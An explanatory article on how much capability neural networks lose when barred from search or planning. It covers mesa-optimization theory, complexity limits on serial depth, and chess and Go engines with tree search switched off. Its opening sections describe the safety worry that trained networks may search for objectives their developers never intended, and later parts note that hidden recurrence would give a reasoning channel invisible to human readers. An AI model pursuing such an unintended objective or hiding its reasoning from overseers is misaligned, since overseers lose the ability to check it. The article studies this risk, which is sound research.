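# The capability cost of denying neural networks internal search and planning

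## What it means to deny a network search, and how the cost is measured

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training automatically adjusts the weights until the program scores well on a measure chosen by its developers. The developers don't choose the method by which the trained network reaches its answers, and for large networks nobody can fully describe that method. Some AI safety researchers worry that networks may learn to search, which means generating several candidate actions, plans or answers, evaluating them, and choosing based on the results. A network that searches must rank its candidates by some standard, and training may produce one that its developers never intended. One proposed remedy is to prevent trained networks from searching. How much capability they would lose depends on how much of their ability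 comes from search, and on what counts as search.

The usual vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimizer in this sense, because it searches through possible weights. A mesa-optimizer is a network produced by training that is itself an optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"). The base objective is the measure that training used to select the network, and the mesa-objective is the standard by which the network ranks its own options. Whether a system is an optimizer depends only on its mechanism. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because only its designer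 ran a search.

In their example, every door in the training mazes is red, and an agent earns its reward by reaching a door. An agent that ranks routes by whether they end at a door and an agent that ranks them by whether they end at something red will earn the same reward throughout training. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the second agent will navigate competently to a red object instead of a door. Hubinger added on the podcast AXRP (2021) that behaviour in training cannot reveal whether a network searches, since a set of heuristics (rules of thumb) may produce identical outputs there and generalize differently afterwards. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that mesa-optimizers can arise in any flexible model that learns by gradient descent, the standard training method, including models that predict the next word.

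Hubinger and colleagues suggested that it might be possible to prevent mesa-optimizers from arising, in which case developers would not need to match the mesa-objective to the base objective. They also expected varied tasks to favour networks that search, which is why one might suspect that prevention would reduce capability. They noted that their concern assumes search is what gives a system a coherent objective. They thought this assumption reasonable but left open whether search is necessary or sufficient. If it is not necessary, a network without search could still pursue the wrong objective, and banning search would improve safety less than it seems to.

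### One chess position, solved three ways

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) gives a chess puzzle in which White's only winning move is knight to g6. The move looks like a blunder because a black pawn can take the knight. But Black has no other reply, and after the capture White's rook checkmates on h4. To find the knight move by reasoning, a player has to plan, which means choosing a present action by working out later actions and their consequences.

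A conventional engine plans with a hand-written program that tries out moves, but it cannot try them all. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives figures of about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game for chess, and about 250 and 150 for Go. The paper's program, AlphaGo, was the first to beat a professional at full-sized Go. It used two kinds of network to reduce the search. A policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability, so the program can concentrate on a few moves. A value network estimates who will win from a position, so the program need not play every line to its end. Each estimate takes one forward pass, which is a single run of the input through all the network's layers. AlphaZero, the later system that also plays chess, has one network with both a policy output and a value output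 (*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2021).

The program that calls these networks is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). It keeps a tree with the present position at the root. For every move in the tree it stores the policy network's probability P, the number of visits N, and the average value Q of the positions it has examined beyond that move. Then it repeats four steps, often hundreds of times or more for one move of the game:

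1. Select. Starting at the root, the program follows the move with the highest Q + u until it reaches the edge of the tree. The bonus u is proportional to P/(1 + N), so it favours moves the policy network rates highly and shrinks as visits pile up.
2. Expand. The program adds the position it has reached to the tree, and the policy network supplies a P for each legal move there.
3. Evaluate. The value network estimates the winner from that position. AlphaGo mixed this estimate with the result of a fast game played out to the end; AlphaZero, in the account that *AlphaViT* (2024) gives of it, uses the network's estimate alone.
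4. Back up. The program adds one visit to every move along the path and updates each average Q with the new value.

When the simulations run out, the program plays the most visited move at the root.

Suppose the policy network gives knight to g6 a probability of only 3% in the puzzle. The first visits return poor values because White has lost a knight. Some visits later, the program extends the line by one move, reaches checkmate, and backs up a certain win. Q for the knight move rises, so the select step sends most of the remaining simulations to that move, and it ends up with the most visits. This search is external because the program generates and compares the candidate moves, while the network only returns probabilities and values when queried.

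Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine modeled on AlphaZero, can find the same knight move with its search program switched off. Its policy network chooses a move from the position in one forward pass through 15 layers. Jenner and colleagues found evidence that on hard puzzles the network represents the later move, here the rook's, and uses it to choose the first one. This kind of planning happens inside the network's computation, and no programmer wrote it. Full internal search would also require the network to generate and compare alternative lines, but their evidence concerns only the best line.

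A third network might play the knight move because training has already stored the answer to similar positions in its weights. Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, calls such computation amortized, in contrast to direct optimization, which works out each new case on the spot. The term comes from statistics, which borrowed it from accounting. Collecting solutions and learning from them takes a lot of computation, but each later answer takes little, so the initial work is worthwhile if there are enough answers. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues had Stockfish, a chess engine that searches, score 15.3 billion moves at 50 milliseconds each, which comes to about 8,864 days of computing, or 24 years on one machine. A network with 270 million weights then learned to predict the scores.

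Almost every game of chess soon reaches positions that no training set contains, so the network of Ruoss and colleagues must have learned something more general than a lookup table. It is hard to tell from outside whether what it learned includes look-ahead. Millidge restates the worry about mesa-optimizers as the question of whether training for amortized answers will sometimes build a direct optimizer inside the network, because for some problems that is the best way to get the answer right.

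### Four restrictions

"No search" can therefore mean several rules of very different severity.

1. No external search. This forbids AlphaGo, AlphaZero, Stockfish and Leela in the form in which they normally play. It also forbids a program that draws many answers from a language model and keeps the one with the best score. The network itself may compute whatever it likes. One borderline case needs a convention: the strongest player of Ruoss and colleagues runs its network once for every legal move and takes the highest score, which is strictly a comparison of candidates. They call it searchless because it explores no further continuations, and most of the literature on game engines draws the line in the same place.
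2. No written reasoning. Current language models often write out intermediate steps, a chain of thought, before they answer. This rule makes them answer directly.
3. No recurrence or extra internal steps. Recurrence means applying the same layers repeatedly and feeding their output back in as input. The rule forbids recurrent networks and also latent reasoning, in which a language model carries its intermediate steps in hidden activations, the numbers passing between its layers, and writes no text. One such design, COCONUT, returns the network's last hidden state to the input where an ordinary model would return a word.
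4. No look-ahead within a single forward pass. This forbids Leela's bare policy network, if Jenner and colleagues are right about it, even though that network has no search program, writes nothing and contains no loop. Only networks that answer from stored heuristics would remain.

The second and third rules both limit serial depth, the number of computing steps that must happen one after another. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) explains that in a transformer, the design behind most language models, text is the only channel that carries results from late layers back to early ones. Without that channel, the model must produce each word of the answer in a single pass. Recurrence would open a second channel, hidden from human readers. *Embedded Agency* (2019) connects depth with safety through the intuition that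 a mesa-optimizer needs time to think. Millidge likewise distinguishes mesa-optimizers that form across several forward passes, which need a way to carry information from one pass to the next, from those that fit inside one pass, where a fixed length and the lack of branching leave little room for a powerful search.

Much of what the third rule forbids is not yet widely used. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hidden serial depth of openly released models has grown slowly in recent years. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A cap near today's depth would therefore limit those models very little. It would mainly restrict designs that developers might otherwise adopt next, such as the full-bandwidth transformer, which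 can carry hidden state through an entire text.

The safety proposal concerns the fourth restriction, but most measurements concern the first two, because an experimenter can switch off a tree search or a chain of thought and run the same network again. An inspector can also check the third restriction, because Sheffield and colleagues designed their measure of depth so that a developer can determine it before training from the architecture, the training recipe and the way the model will run. The fourth restriction has no such switch, because it forbids a computation that the network learns during training without anyone designing it.

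Hubinger and colleagues could offer only indirect ways to discourage a network from learning internal search. Developers might penalize computing time, withhold memory between steps, or train on narrow tasks. They warned that a time penalty could backfire, since a mesa-optimizer that still arises may adopt a crude proxy for the intended objective to save computation. Their remaining suggestion was to supply a hard-coded search such as MCTS, so that training has less to gain from developing one inside the network, but the first restriction forbids this. A developer who cared only about the fourth restriction could keep external search and might recover part of the lost capability, so the capability loss from the fourth restriction can't be calculated by adding to the loss from the first three.

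### Three units of cost

Researchers report the cost of a restriction most often in points, either of accuracy on a test or of Elo. Elo is a rating scale on which the difference between two players predicts the score between them. If one player stands d points above another, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

For a gap of 400 rating points, the power is 10^(−1), or 0.1, and E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, so the stronger player should take about 91% of the points. A gap of 100 gives 64%, 200 gives 76%, and 800 gives 99%.

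Elo ratings can be compared only within one pool of players. On the chess site Lichess, the largest network of Ruoss and colleagues reached 2895 against humans and 2299 against other programs, with the same weights. Accuracy scores bunch together near the top of a test, so they can hide large differences in playing strength. That network solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles and AlphaZero with tree search solved 95.6%, yet AlphaZero finished 171 Elo points ahead in the study's tournament, which corresponds to an expected score of 73% against the network.

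The second unit is the compute needed to recover the lost performance. In AlphaGo, one pass of the value network was nearly as accurate as playing games out to the end with the strongest policy network, and Silver and colleagues reported that it used 15,000 times less computation. That figure covers only computation at the time of use, so a full account must also include the compute used in training and the source of the training data. Stockfish's search produced every score that Ruoss's network learned from, and AlphaZero's network learned from games it played using tree search. Experiments that remove search only after training therefore measure the effect of banning its use. A ban that also covered training would remove this source of training data, and would probably reduce performance more.

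The third unit is years of lag, meaning how long after unrestricted systems a restricted one reaches the same level. It matters most to a developer with competitors. Extra compute can be converted into years if the growth rate of compute is known. Suppose a restricted system needs ten times as much compute, and the compute available to developers, adjusted for better algorithms, triples every year. The restricted system then arrives log 10/log 3, or about 2.1, years late. If growth is only 50% a year, the lag is 5.7 years. No such figure exists when extra compute cannot close the gap, which may happen when a problem needs more consecutive steps than the permitted network has.

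## Theory: what a fixed number of steps can and cannot compute

The expectation that banning search would reduce capability rests largely on two arguments Hubinger and colleagues made in 2019 about which tasks lead training to produce a network that searches.

### Why some tasks reward search

The first argument, about generalization, comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who measure optimization in bits. One bit halves a set of possible policies. They hypothesize that guaranteeing a given level of performance always takes a minimum number of bits. These bits can come from training, which tunes the network's heuristics in advance, or from search when the network runs. Tuning in advance has to cover every situation the network might meet, while search only has to handle the current one.

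They sketch this in a toy model. Suppose an environment contains N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy, and training has P bits to spend. Producing a network that can do x bits of search uses up f(x) of them, and training spreads the rest evenly over the N situations. Each situation then receives

(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total, and training should favour the x that makes this sum largest. If each extra bit of search costs more than the last, the best x is the one where f′(x) = N, so more varied environments favour more search. Hubinger and colleagues leave f open. Take f(x) = x² and P = 10,000 as an illustration. With 10 situations, a network without search gets 1,000 bits for each, and the best amount of search raises that only to 1,002.5. With 100 situations the figures are 100 and 125, so a ban would cost a fifth of the total.

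The other argument, from compression, is that training tends to favour simple solutions, and a search procedure can be much shorter to describe than the behaviour it produces. A program that finds a path through any maze is shorter than a list of every turn in one long enough maze. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it might produce the general maze solver even from a single maze. Go and chess have vast numbers of positions, but one strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, works in all of them. Search has no such advantage in tic-tac-toe, because a few simple rules already give perfect play.

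Several premises of these arguments are empirical. Real situations overlap, so heuristics tuned for one often help in another, and when they do, the toy model overstates the advantage of search. Search also helps only if the network can list its options, predict their results and rank those results well, which is easier in chess than in an unfamiliar situation. Hubinger and colleagues add that gradient descent must be able to reach a searching network through small improvements, and a partly learned search procedure may not improve performance at all. They thought a plain network that played chess well would plausibly have to learn something like tree search. Ruoss's network plays well, but that alone doesn't show whether they were right.

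### One pass is a shallow circuit

Complexity theory has theorems about serial depth, though it can't settle those premises. Its basic model is the circuit, a set of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT, wired together without loops. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth measures how long a computation takes even with unlimited parallel hardware.

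The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size in the input length n can solve. Each gate may read any number of inputs, and the circuits may include majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1 and so make counting possible. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that one pass through a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within TC0 if the transformer stores each number with about log n bits of precision. Each layer processes all input positions at once, so a longer input makes the circuit wider but no deeper. This parallelism also makes transformers efficient to train, and Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any equally parallel design has similar limits.

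Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 is smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. If they are right, no such transformer can solve all systems of linear equations in one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal's list of unreachable problems also includes general planning and propositional satisfiability, but ordinary computers probably have no efficient general method for those either, so a restriction that rules them out loses little. The losses that matter are on problems that a serial computer can solve quickly but a shallow circuit can't. One example is planning in a Markov decision process, where actions have chance outcomes with known probabilities. Polynomial-time methods exist for this, but under common conjectures no circuit of logarithmic depth can do it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who give this example, infer that a network of limited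 depth would struggle to do a lot of planning within one forward pass.

### Five cups

A simpler problem shows where the difficulty comes from. Five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone makes n swaps, each between any two cups. The network receives the list of swaps and must give the final order.

Suppose the swaps exchange positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 5, then 1 and 3, then 4 and 5. A network that writes down the order after each swap produces

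BACDE, BECDA, CEBDA, CEBAD.

Each entry depends only on the previous entry and the next swap, so one pass can produce it however long the list is. A list of n swaps takes n passes.

A network that must answer at once has to fit all n updates into a fixed number of layers. It can't just count the swaps of each kind, because their order matters. Swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 turns ABC into BCA, while the reverse order gives CAB. It could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, turning each pair into a single rearrangement, then combine those rearrangements in pairs, and so on. Each round halves the list, so 32 swaps take 5 rounds and 1,024 take 10. If each round needs a layer, a network with a fixed number of layers fails once n is large enough. Memorizing the answers doesn't work either, because with ten possible swaps there are 10ⁿ lists of n swaps.

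Nobody knows a method that needs only a constant number of rounds, and there is good reason to doubt that one exists. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that tracking rearrangements of five or more objects is complete for NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve in depth proportional to log n. "Complete" means that every other problem in NC1 can be converted into this one, so a constant-depth solution for five objects would make TC0 and NC1 equal. Most theorists think they differ, but nobody has proved it. Allowing only swaps doesn't make the problem easier, because a few swaps can produce any rearrangement. Constant-depth circuits do exist for up to four objects.

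Writing down intermediate results works for far more than the cups example. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and T written steps can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. In their construction, each pass through the transformer looks up the two values that one gate needs, computes the gate's output and writes it as a token. That token becomes part of the input, so the next pass can use it from the first layer. They also trained transformers to compose random rearrangements of five objects. The models learned this with a chain of thought, but without one their accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing one of five positions.

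A chain of thought adds computational power only if it is long enough. In the model of Li and colleagues, a chain of about log n tokens adds nothing, because there are only polynomially many chains of that length. A shallow circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the one that is consistent with the transformer's own outputs. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) likewise concludes that logarithmic chains add little power, while chains that grow in proportion to n help on sequential problems. Recurrence can also overcome the limit. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024), a recurrent network learns to compose permutations with a single layer.

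### The ceiling of a task

A proof that one pass can't solve a problem shows only that it fails on some inputs, but the capability cost depends on how many. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) therefore define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it. They fix the circuit's depth and the rate at which its size may grow before considering large input lengths, because otherwise a big enough lookup table would solve the task at any single length. A procedure that runs a transformer a constant number of times is also a shallow circuit, so it can't exceed the ceiling.

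Their test problems generalize the cups. The input is a list of n elements of a group, which is a set with a suitable rule for multiplying its elements, and the answer is their product. In the group S5, the elements are the 120 rearrangements of five cups. The group A5 contains only the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. He and colleagues distinguish three degrees of seriality:

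- A task is inherently serial if no shallow circuit answers every input correctly. The ceiling may still be close to 100%. If almost every list from A5 contains at most three moves that change anything, a shallow circuit can pick out those three and multiply them.
- A task is average-case serial if shallow circuits fail on at least some fixed fraction of long inputs. With random elements of S5, a circuit can count the odd rearrangements, work out which 60 of the 120 final orders remain possible, and guess among them. Its accuracy is 1/60, twice the chance level.
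- A task is maximally serial if shallow circuits do no better than guessing, apart from a vanishing advantage. This is the case for random elements of A5, where both chance and the ceiling are 1/60.

He and colleagues then prove three theorems about what a transformer can do without the content of its chain. Under the Necessity theorem, accuracy can't exceed the ceiling if the chain is replaced with filler or other text chosen without reading the chain, because the answer then comes from a constant number of passes over the input.

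The Depth theorem limits how accurate a model can be when a shallow procedure can imitate its chains. If the distribution of the procedure's chains differs from the model's by η on average, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the model's accuracy can exceed the ceiling by at most η. A model that scores 90% on a task with a ceiling of 10% must therefore write chains whose distribution differs from that of every shallow imitation by at least 0.8 on average. Its tokens must build on one another over a number of rounds that grows with the input.

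According to the Locality theorem, a shallow circuit can read the answer from the input and the finished chain as accurately as the model does, because the model needs only one more pass to produce it. All the serial work must therefore happen in the chain. The same argument applies to latent reasoning. A model with a constant number of hidden steps can still compute only what a shallow circuit can, and exceeding that limit requires a number of steps that grows with the input.

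To test the predictions, He and colleagues trained small transformers with 2, 4 or 8 layers. With a chain of running products, the 4-layer models reached 100% accuracy on A5 at every length up to 128. Replacing the chain with filler, random tokens or a template lowered accuracy to 1.5–1.9%, where chance is 1.7%. Models trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer showed the same pattern. At length 32, they scored 71% to 80% with their chains and stayed at chance without them.

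They also trained models to answer in one pass, with the correct running product as a target at every position. On A5, these models could follow about 8 moves with 2 layers, 30 with 4 layers and 110 with 8 layers. The table compares theory with the results of 4-layer one-pass models on lists of 128 elements.

| Group | Chance | Ceiling | One-pass accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z60: addition on a clock with 60 hours | 1/60 | 1 | about 1 |
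| A4 × Z5: even rearrangements of four cups, and a clock with 5 hours | 1/60 | 1 | about 1/4 |
| S5: all rearrangements of five cups | 1/120 | 1/60 | about 1/60 |
| A5: even rearrangements of five cups | 1/60 | 1/60 | about 1/60 |

The second row shows that training may not produce a model that does everything the theory allows. A shallow circuit can solve A4 × Z5, but the trained models computed only the part of the answer that can be found by counting and guessed among the four remaining candidates. When the final answer was the only training target, one-pass models stayed at chance on all four groups, even for sums of eight numbers on the clock. Banning intermediate steps can therefore reduce capability more in practice than the theorems imply.

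Models with chains also failed to train in some cases. He and colleagues trained some models to write only every second running product, and these models' accuracy stayed at chance. One pass is easily deep enough to multiply two more elements into a product, so a lack of serial depth can't explain the failure.

### Which results depend on conjectures

Merrill and Sabharwal's TC0 bound and the construction by Li and colleagues do not depend on any unproven conjecture. Necessity, Depth and Locality do not either, because they compare a model with the ceiling of a task, whatever that ceiling is. The value of 1/60 for S5 and A5, however, depends on the conjecture that TC0 is different from NC1. If the two classes were equal, constant-depth circuits could track five cups perfectly. The paper by He and colleagues assumes a slightly stronger version of the conjecture, in which every shallow circuit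 design fails at all sufficiently large lengths. The usual version gives the same bounds for infinitely many lengths, though perhaps not for all large ones.

Transformers with coarser arithmetic have an unconditional limit. Li and colleagues proved that if a transformer stores every number with a fixed number of bits and rounds after each operation, one pass falls within AC0, which is TC0 without majority gates. Circuits in AC0 provably can't compute parity, meaning whether a list of bits contains an odd number of ones. They can't track the cups either, because a circuit that did could also compute parity. If a swap of positions 1 and 2 stands for a one, and a swap of positions 3 and 4 for a zero, cup A ends in position 2 exactly when the number of ones is odd.

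Real models use a fixed number of bits, usually 16 or 32, but that can be enough to count at practical lengths. The one-pass models of He and colleagues solved parity in 15 of 18 training runs. TC0 is therefore the better guide to what such models can do, and its limit on cup-tracking still depends on an unproven assumption.

### How far the limits reach

All these bounds are asymptotic, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that a transformer may solve the same problems easily when n is small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated that one pass of Google's Gemma 3 models takes at most 4,490 consecutive elementary operations in the smallest version and 11,662 in the largest. Each layer uses many of these operations, such as adding two numbers, so the number of reasoning steps is much smaller. That number can still be enough for some planning, as the evidence of look-ahead in Leela's 15 layers suggests.

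Extra layers also raise the limit quickly. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a depth proportional to log n is enough to track state in problems like the cups, and to decide whether two points in a graph are connected. At that rate, going from a thousand steps to a million takes only twice the depth. Depth has grown slowly in recent years, however, and Sheffield and colleagues estimate that doubling it by running layers in a loop would match years of ordinary scaling. They think OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may already be two or three times as deep as the company's earlier models. A rule against recurrence would prevent looping but would still allow developers to stack more layers.

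It is unclear how much useful work resembles the cups problem. The ceiling depends on which inputs occur, as the lists with only three effective moves show, and nobody knows the ceiling for ordinary mathematics or programming. Open reasoning models keep part of their accuracy on mathematical benchmarks when He and colleagues erase their chains, so one pass must be enough to solve some of those problems. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that limited depth might help learning by narrowing the range of functions a network can represent, though they have no evidence for this.

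Serial computation is also different from search. Tracking cups takes many consecutive steps, but each step has one correct result and the network never compares or ranks alternatives by an objective, so a rule against search could allow it. Conversely, a shallow circuit can search by scoring a polynomial number of candidates in parallel and choosing the best, as long as scoring each one takes few steps. Fixed depth mainly limits searches in which earlier results determine what to examine next, as in Monte Carlo tree search. The theorems therefore help to estimate how much capability a network loses without written reasoning and recurrence, but not how much more it would lose if it also couldn't look ahead within a single pass.

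Hubinger and colleagues offer a conjecture, which they call speculative, that bears on this further loss. They propose that neither the shallowest nor the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. If so, every problem that a searching circuit can solve also has a search-free solution that is at least as shallow, and another that is at least as small. The shallow one might be too large to use, because a lookup table is shallow but grows exponentially with the length of the input. The small one might have a much longer description than a search procedure, and training might never find it.

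## Chess, Go and Hex engines with tree search switched off

Board-game engines give the most direct measurements of how much the first restriction reduces capability, because the same network can play with tree search on or off. With search off, the networks keep any look-ahead learned in their layers during training, so these experiments provide little evidence about the fourth restriction. They also test only a ban on search during play, not during training, since AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero and Leela Chess Zero all trained on games played with search.

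### AlphaZero and Leela in three forms

Ruoss and colleagues entered AlphaZero and Leela in a tournament of about 22,000 games, each in three forms. The policy-only form runs the network once and plays the move with the highest probability. The value-only form runs the network on the position after each legal move and picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off. The full form uses MCTS with 400 simulations per move. All six players also attempted 10,000 chess puzzles, and a puzzle counted as solved only if the player found the whole winning sequence.

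| Player | Elo | Expected score against its own full form | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1777 | 1.8% | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | 1992 | 6.0% | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | 2292 | 3.7% | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | 2418 | 7.4% | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2858 | | 99.6% |

Without search, playing from the policy alone, AlphaZero's rating drops by 693 Elo points and Leela's by 566. By the Elo formula, AlphaZero would be expected to score about 2 out of 100 against its full version with search, and Leela about 4 out of 100. On chess puzzles, search reduces Leela's failure rate from 11.4% to 0.4%.

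Value-only play still looks one move ahead, so a strict ban on external search would allow only policy play, which takes a single pass through the network. That would leave AlphaZero at 1777 and Leela at 2292.

A chess position has about 30 legal moves on average, so value play needs about 30 passes per move, while policy play needs one. That thirtyfold increase gains AlphaZero 215 points and Leela 126. Going from value play to tree search with 400 simulations multiplies the passes by only about 13 but gains another 478 and 440 points. Tree search makes better use of its passes because it follows the promising lines deeper, while value play uses a pass on every bad move. In timing tests by Ruoss and colleagues, Leela took 117 milliseconds per move for value play and 116 for the full search, partly because their value player evaluated the moves one after another. In those tests, a rule that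 allowed value play but banned tree search would have saved no time and made Leela 440 points weaker.

The size of the loss depends on the tournament. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), the first version of the same paper, rated AlphaZero at 1620 with its policy alone, 1853 with its value network and 2502 with search. The loss from policy-only play was 882 points, almost 200 more than in the revised version, whose tournament had more players and varied the openings differently. Leela's three forms also played on Lichess, mostly against other programs, where its loss was only 396 points, though each form played fewer than 50 games. The statistical margins of 15 to 25 points on the tournament ratings therefore understate the uncertainty, although the loss is several hundred points in every case.

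A better network can make up for much of the missing search. Leela's policy plays 515 points above AlphaZero's policy and only 178 below AlphaZero with 400 simulations, so it recovers about three quarters of what AlphaZero loses without search. Leela itself still loses 566 points when its search is switched off.

### A larger gap in Go

Switching off search lowers the rating about three times as much in Go as in chess. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero for 40 days on 29 million games against itself. It reached a rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move, and 3,055 when the raw network played its most probable move. By the Elo formula, that gap of 2,130 rating points means the raw network would score roughly one point in 200,000 games against the full program, though nobody could check this by playing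 the games.

Part of the difference comes from the test conditions, since five seconds on four specialized chips allow far more than 400 simulations. Chess also has many draws, which pull scores towards 50% and compress the ratings of strong players. Go may also be harder to play from stored knowledge. For example, a ladder is a forced chase that can run across the whole board, with each step easy to predict from the last. Human beginners learn ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training. This fits the theory of serial depth, because reading a ladder takes many consecutive steps, though the delay could have other causes.

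The raw network stood 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in October 2015 with a search spread over 176 graphics processors. Its expected score is 37% against AlphaGo Fan and 2% against AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. Two years of better training had brought the network without search almost level with the 2015 system, but by then the full system with search was 2,000 points ahead of the raw network.

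Search adds much less in some other systems. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) tests MAV, a language model trained on board games, with and without MCTS. In chess, 100 simulations raised its rating by only 68 points, which gives an expected score of 60% against the version without search. The gain in Hex was similar, but in Connect Four every version with search gained at least 244 points, an expected score of 80%. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 simulations added another 74 points in chess. How much a ban on search weakens an engine therefore depends on the game, the network and the amount of search removed.

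### A network trained on Stockfish's scores

The 270-million-weight transformer of Ruoss and colleagues has 16 layers and learned chess without playing any games. It takes a position written as 77 characters and one candidate move, and outputs a probability for each of 128 equal intervals between a 0% and a 100% chance of winning. The average of that distribution is the move's score. Like the value-only players, the model chooses a move by comparing options only one move ahead.

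Memorization contributed little to the network's 95.4% score on the puzzles, since only 1.33% of the positions appear in its training data. Its tournament rating was 2299. Stockfish was rated 2711 and solved 99.8% of the puzzles with 50 milliseconds per move, the same limit it had when it produced the training scores. The 412-point rating gap implies an expected score of 91% for Stockfish against the network.

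Ruoss and colleagues trained three small networks on the same number of examples. One predicted the value of a move, another predicted the value of a position, and the third predicted Stockfish's choice directly, so it could play in a single pass. The two value predictors, which choose a move by comparing the values of all the legal ones, finished 252 and 264 Elo points above the one-pass player. This comparison may account for only part of their lead because, as Ruoss and colleagues point out, the one-pass network learned only which move was best and nothing about how good the alternatives were.

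With the number of weights held fixed, adding layers improved puzzle accuracy up to a point. Accuracy was 54.7% with 2 layers, oddly only 40.5% with 4, then 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. Ruoss and colleagues varied the depth because a transformer might carry out successive steps of a search in successive layers. The results are compatible with that, but deeper networks can also learn better heuristics.

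### Why one player has two ratings

The network's Lichess rating was 2895 against humans, over 174 games, and 2299 against programs, over 228 games. Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations for the gap. Humans and programs rarely play each other on Lichess, so the two rating scales may have diverged. According to a chess master who looked at the games, the network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more severely than people do. People also tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on.

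Playing on matters because the network is poor at finishing games. Its training data gave every forced checkmate a value of 100%, whether it took three moves or thirty, so the network can't distinguish fast wins from slow ones. In one game, a smaller version chose a checkmate in five moves over one in three. The network also has no memory of the plan it was following a move ago. If it keeps switching plans, it can fail to win, and each extra move is another chance for a mistake.

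Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by bringing search back. If the five best moves all score above 99%, their program checks them with Stockfish and, if Stockfish also evaluates them as winning, plays the one Stockfish ranks highest. The published ratings therefore include some help from a search engine in positions the network had almost won. An engine with tree search would not ordinarily need this help, because it can follow a line to checkmate and choose that line over a position that only looks winning.

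### The "grandmaster" dispute

The first version of the paper described the network as playing at grandmaster level and, to its authors' knowledge, as the strongest chess engine without explicit search. Chess players disputed the grandmaster claim, and Leela's developers disputed the claim that it was the strongest such engine.

The international chess federation, FIDE, awards the grandmaster title, which requires a rating of at least 2500 in tournament games with long thinking times. The network's 2895 is a Lichess rating for blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. Strong players usually have higher ratings on Lichess than with FIDE. Blitz also favours the network, which runs a fixed number of passes and so can't use extra time to play better, as a human can. Members of the team replied online that their program had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz. The revised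 paper drops "grandmaster" from its title and limits the claim to games against humans.

Two weeks after the first version appeared, the Leela project (Lc0, 2024) published a comparison on 1,000 difficult Lichess puzzles. Its newest networks solved more of them than the 270-million-weight transformer when both used the one-move procedure. The newest, BT4, did so with its policy alone, in one pass per move. Leela's developers ran these tests and read the transformer's results off a chart, but Ruoss and colleagues later found much the same. They added Leela's T82 network to their tournament, where it scored 2292 using its policy, close to their transformer's 2299, and 2418 when choosing moves by value. In the revised paper, they acknowledge that Leela's networks are stronger without search.

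*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) also calls BT4's policy grandmaster-level, but on weaker evidence. It reports that BT4 won all five games against a human rated above 2100. A player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 76% per game and, if draws are ignored, would win five in a row about a quarter of the time. A player rated well below 2500 could therefore plausibly win 5–0.

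Sources also disagree about what kind of network T82 is. Ruoss and colleagues call it convolutional, meaning that each layer combines information only from neighbouring squares. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes it as a 15-layer transformer with 24 attention heads, which let it pass information between any two squares. Its full name, T82-768x15x24h, supports the second description, since convolutional networks of this type have no attention heads. The confusion probably started with Lc0's *Best Networks*, a download page that lists T82 under "Filters" and "Blocks", terms for convolutional networks. The page uses the same columns for BT4, which is certainly a transformer.

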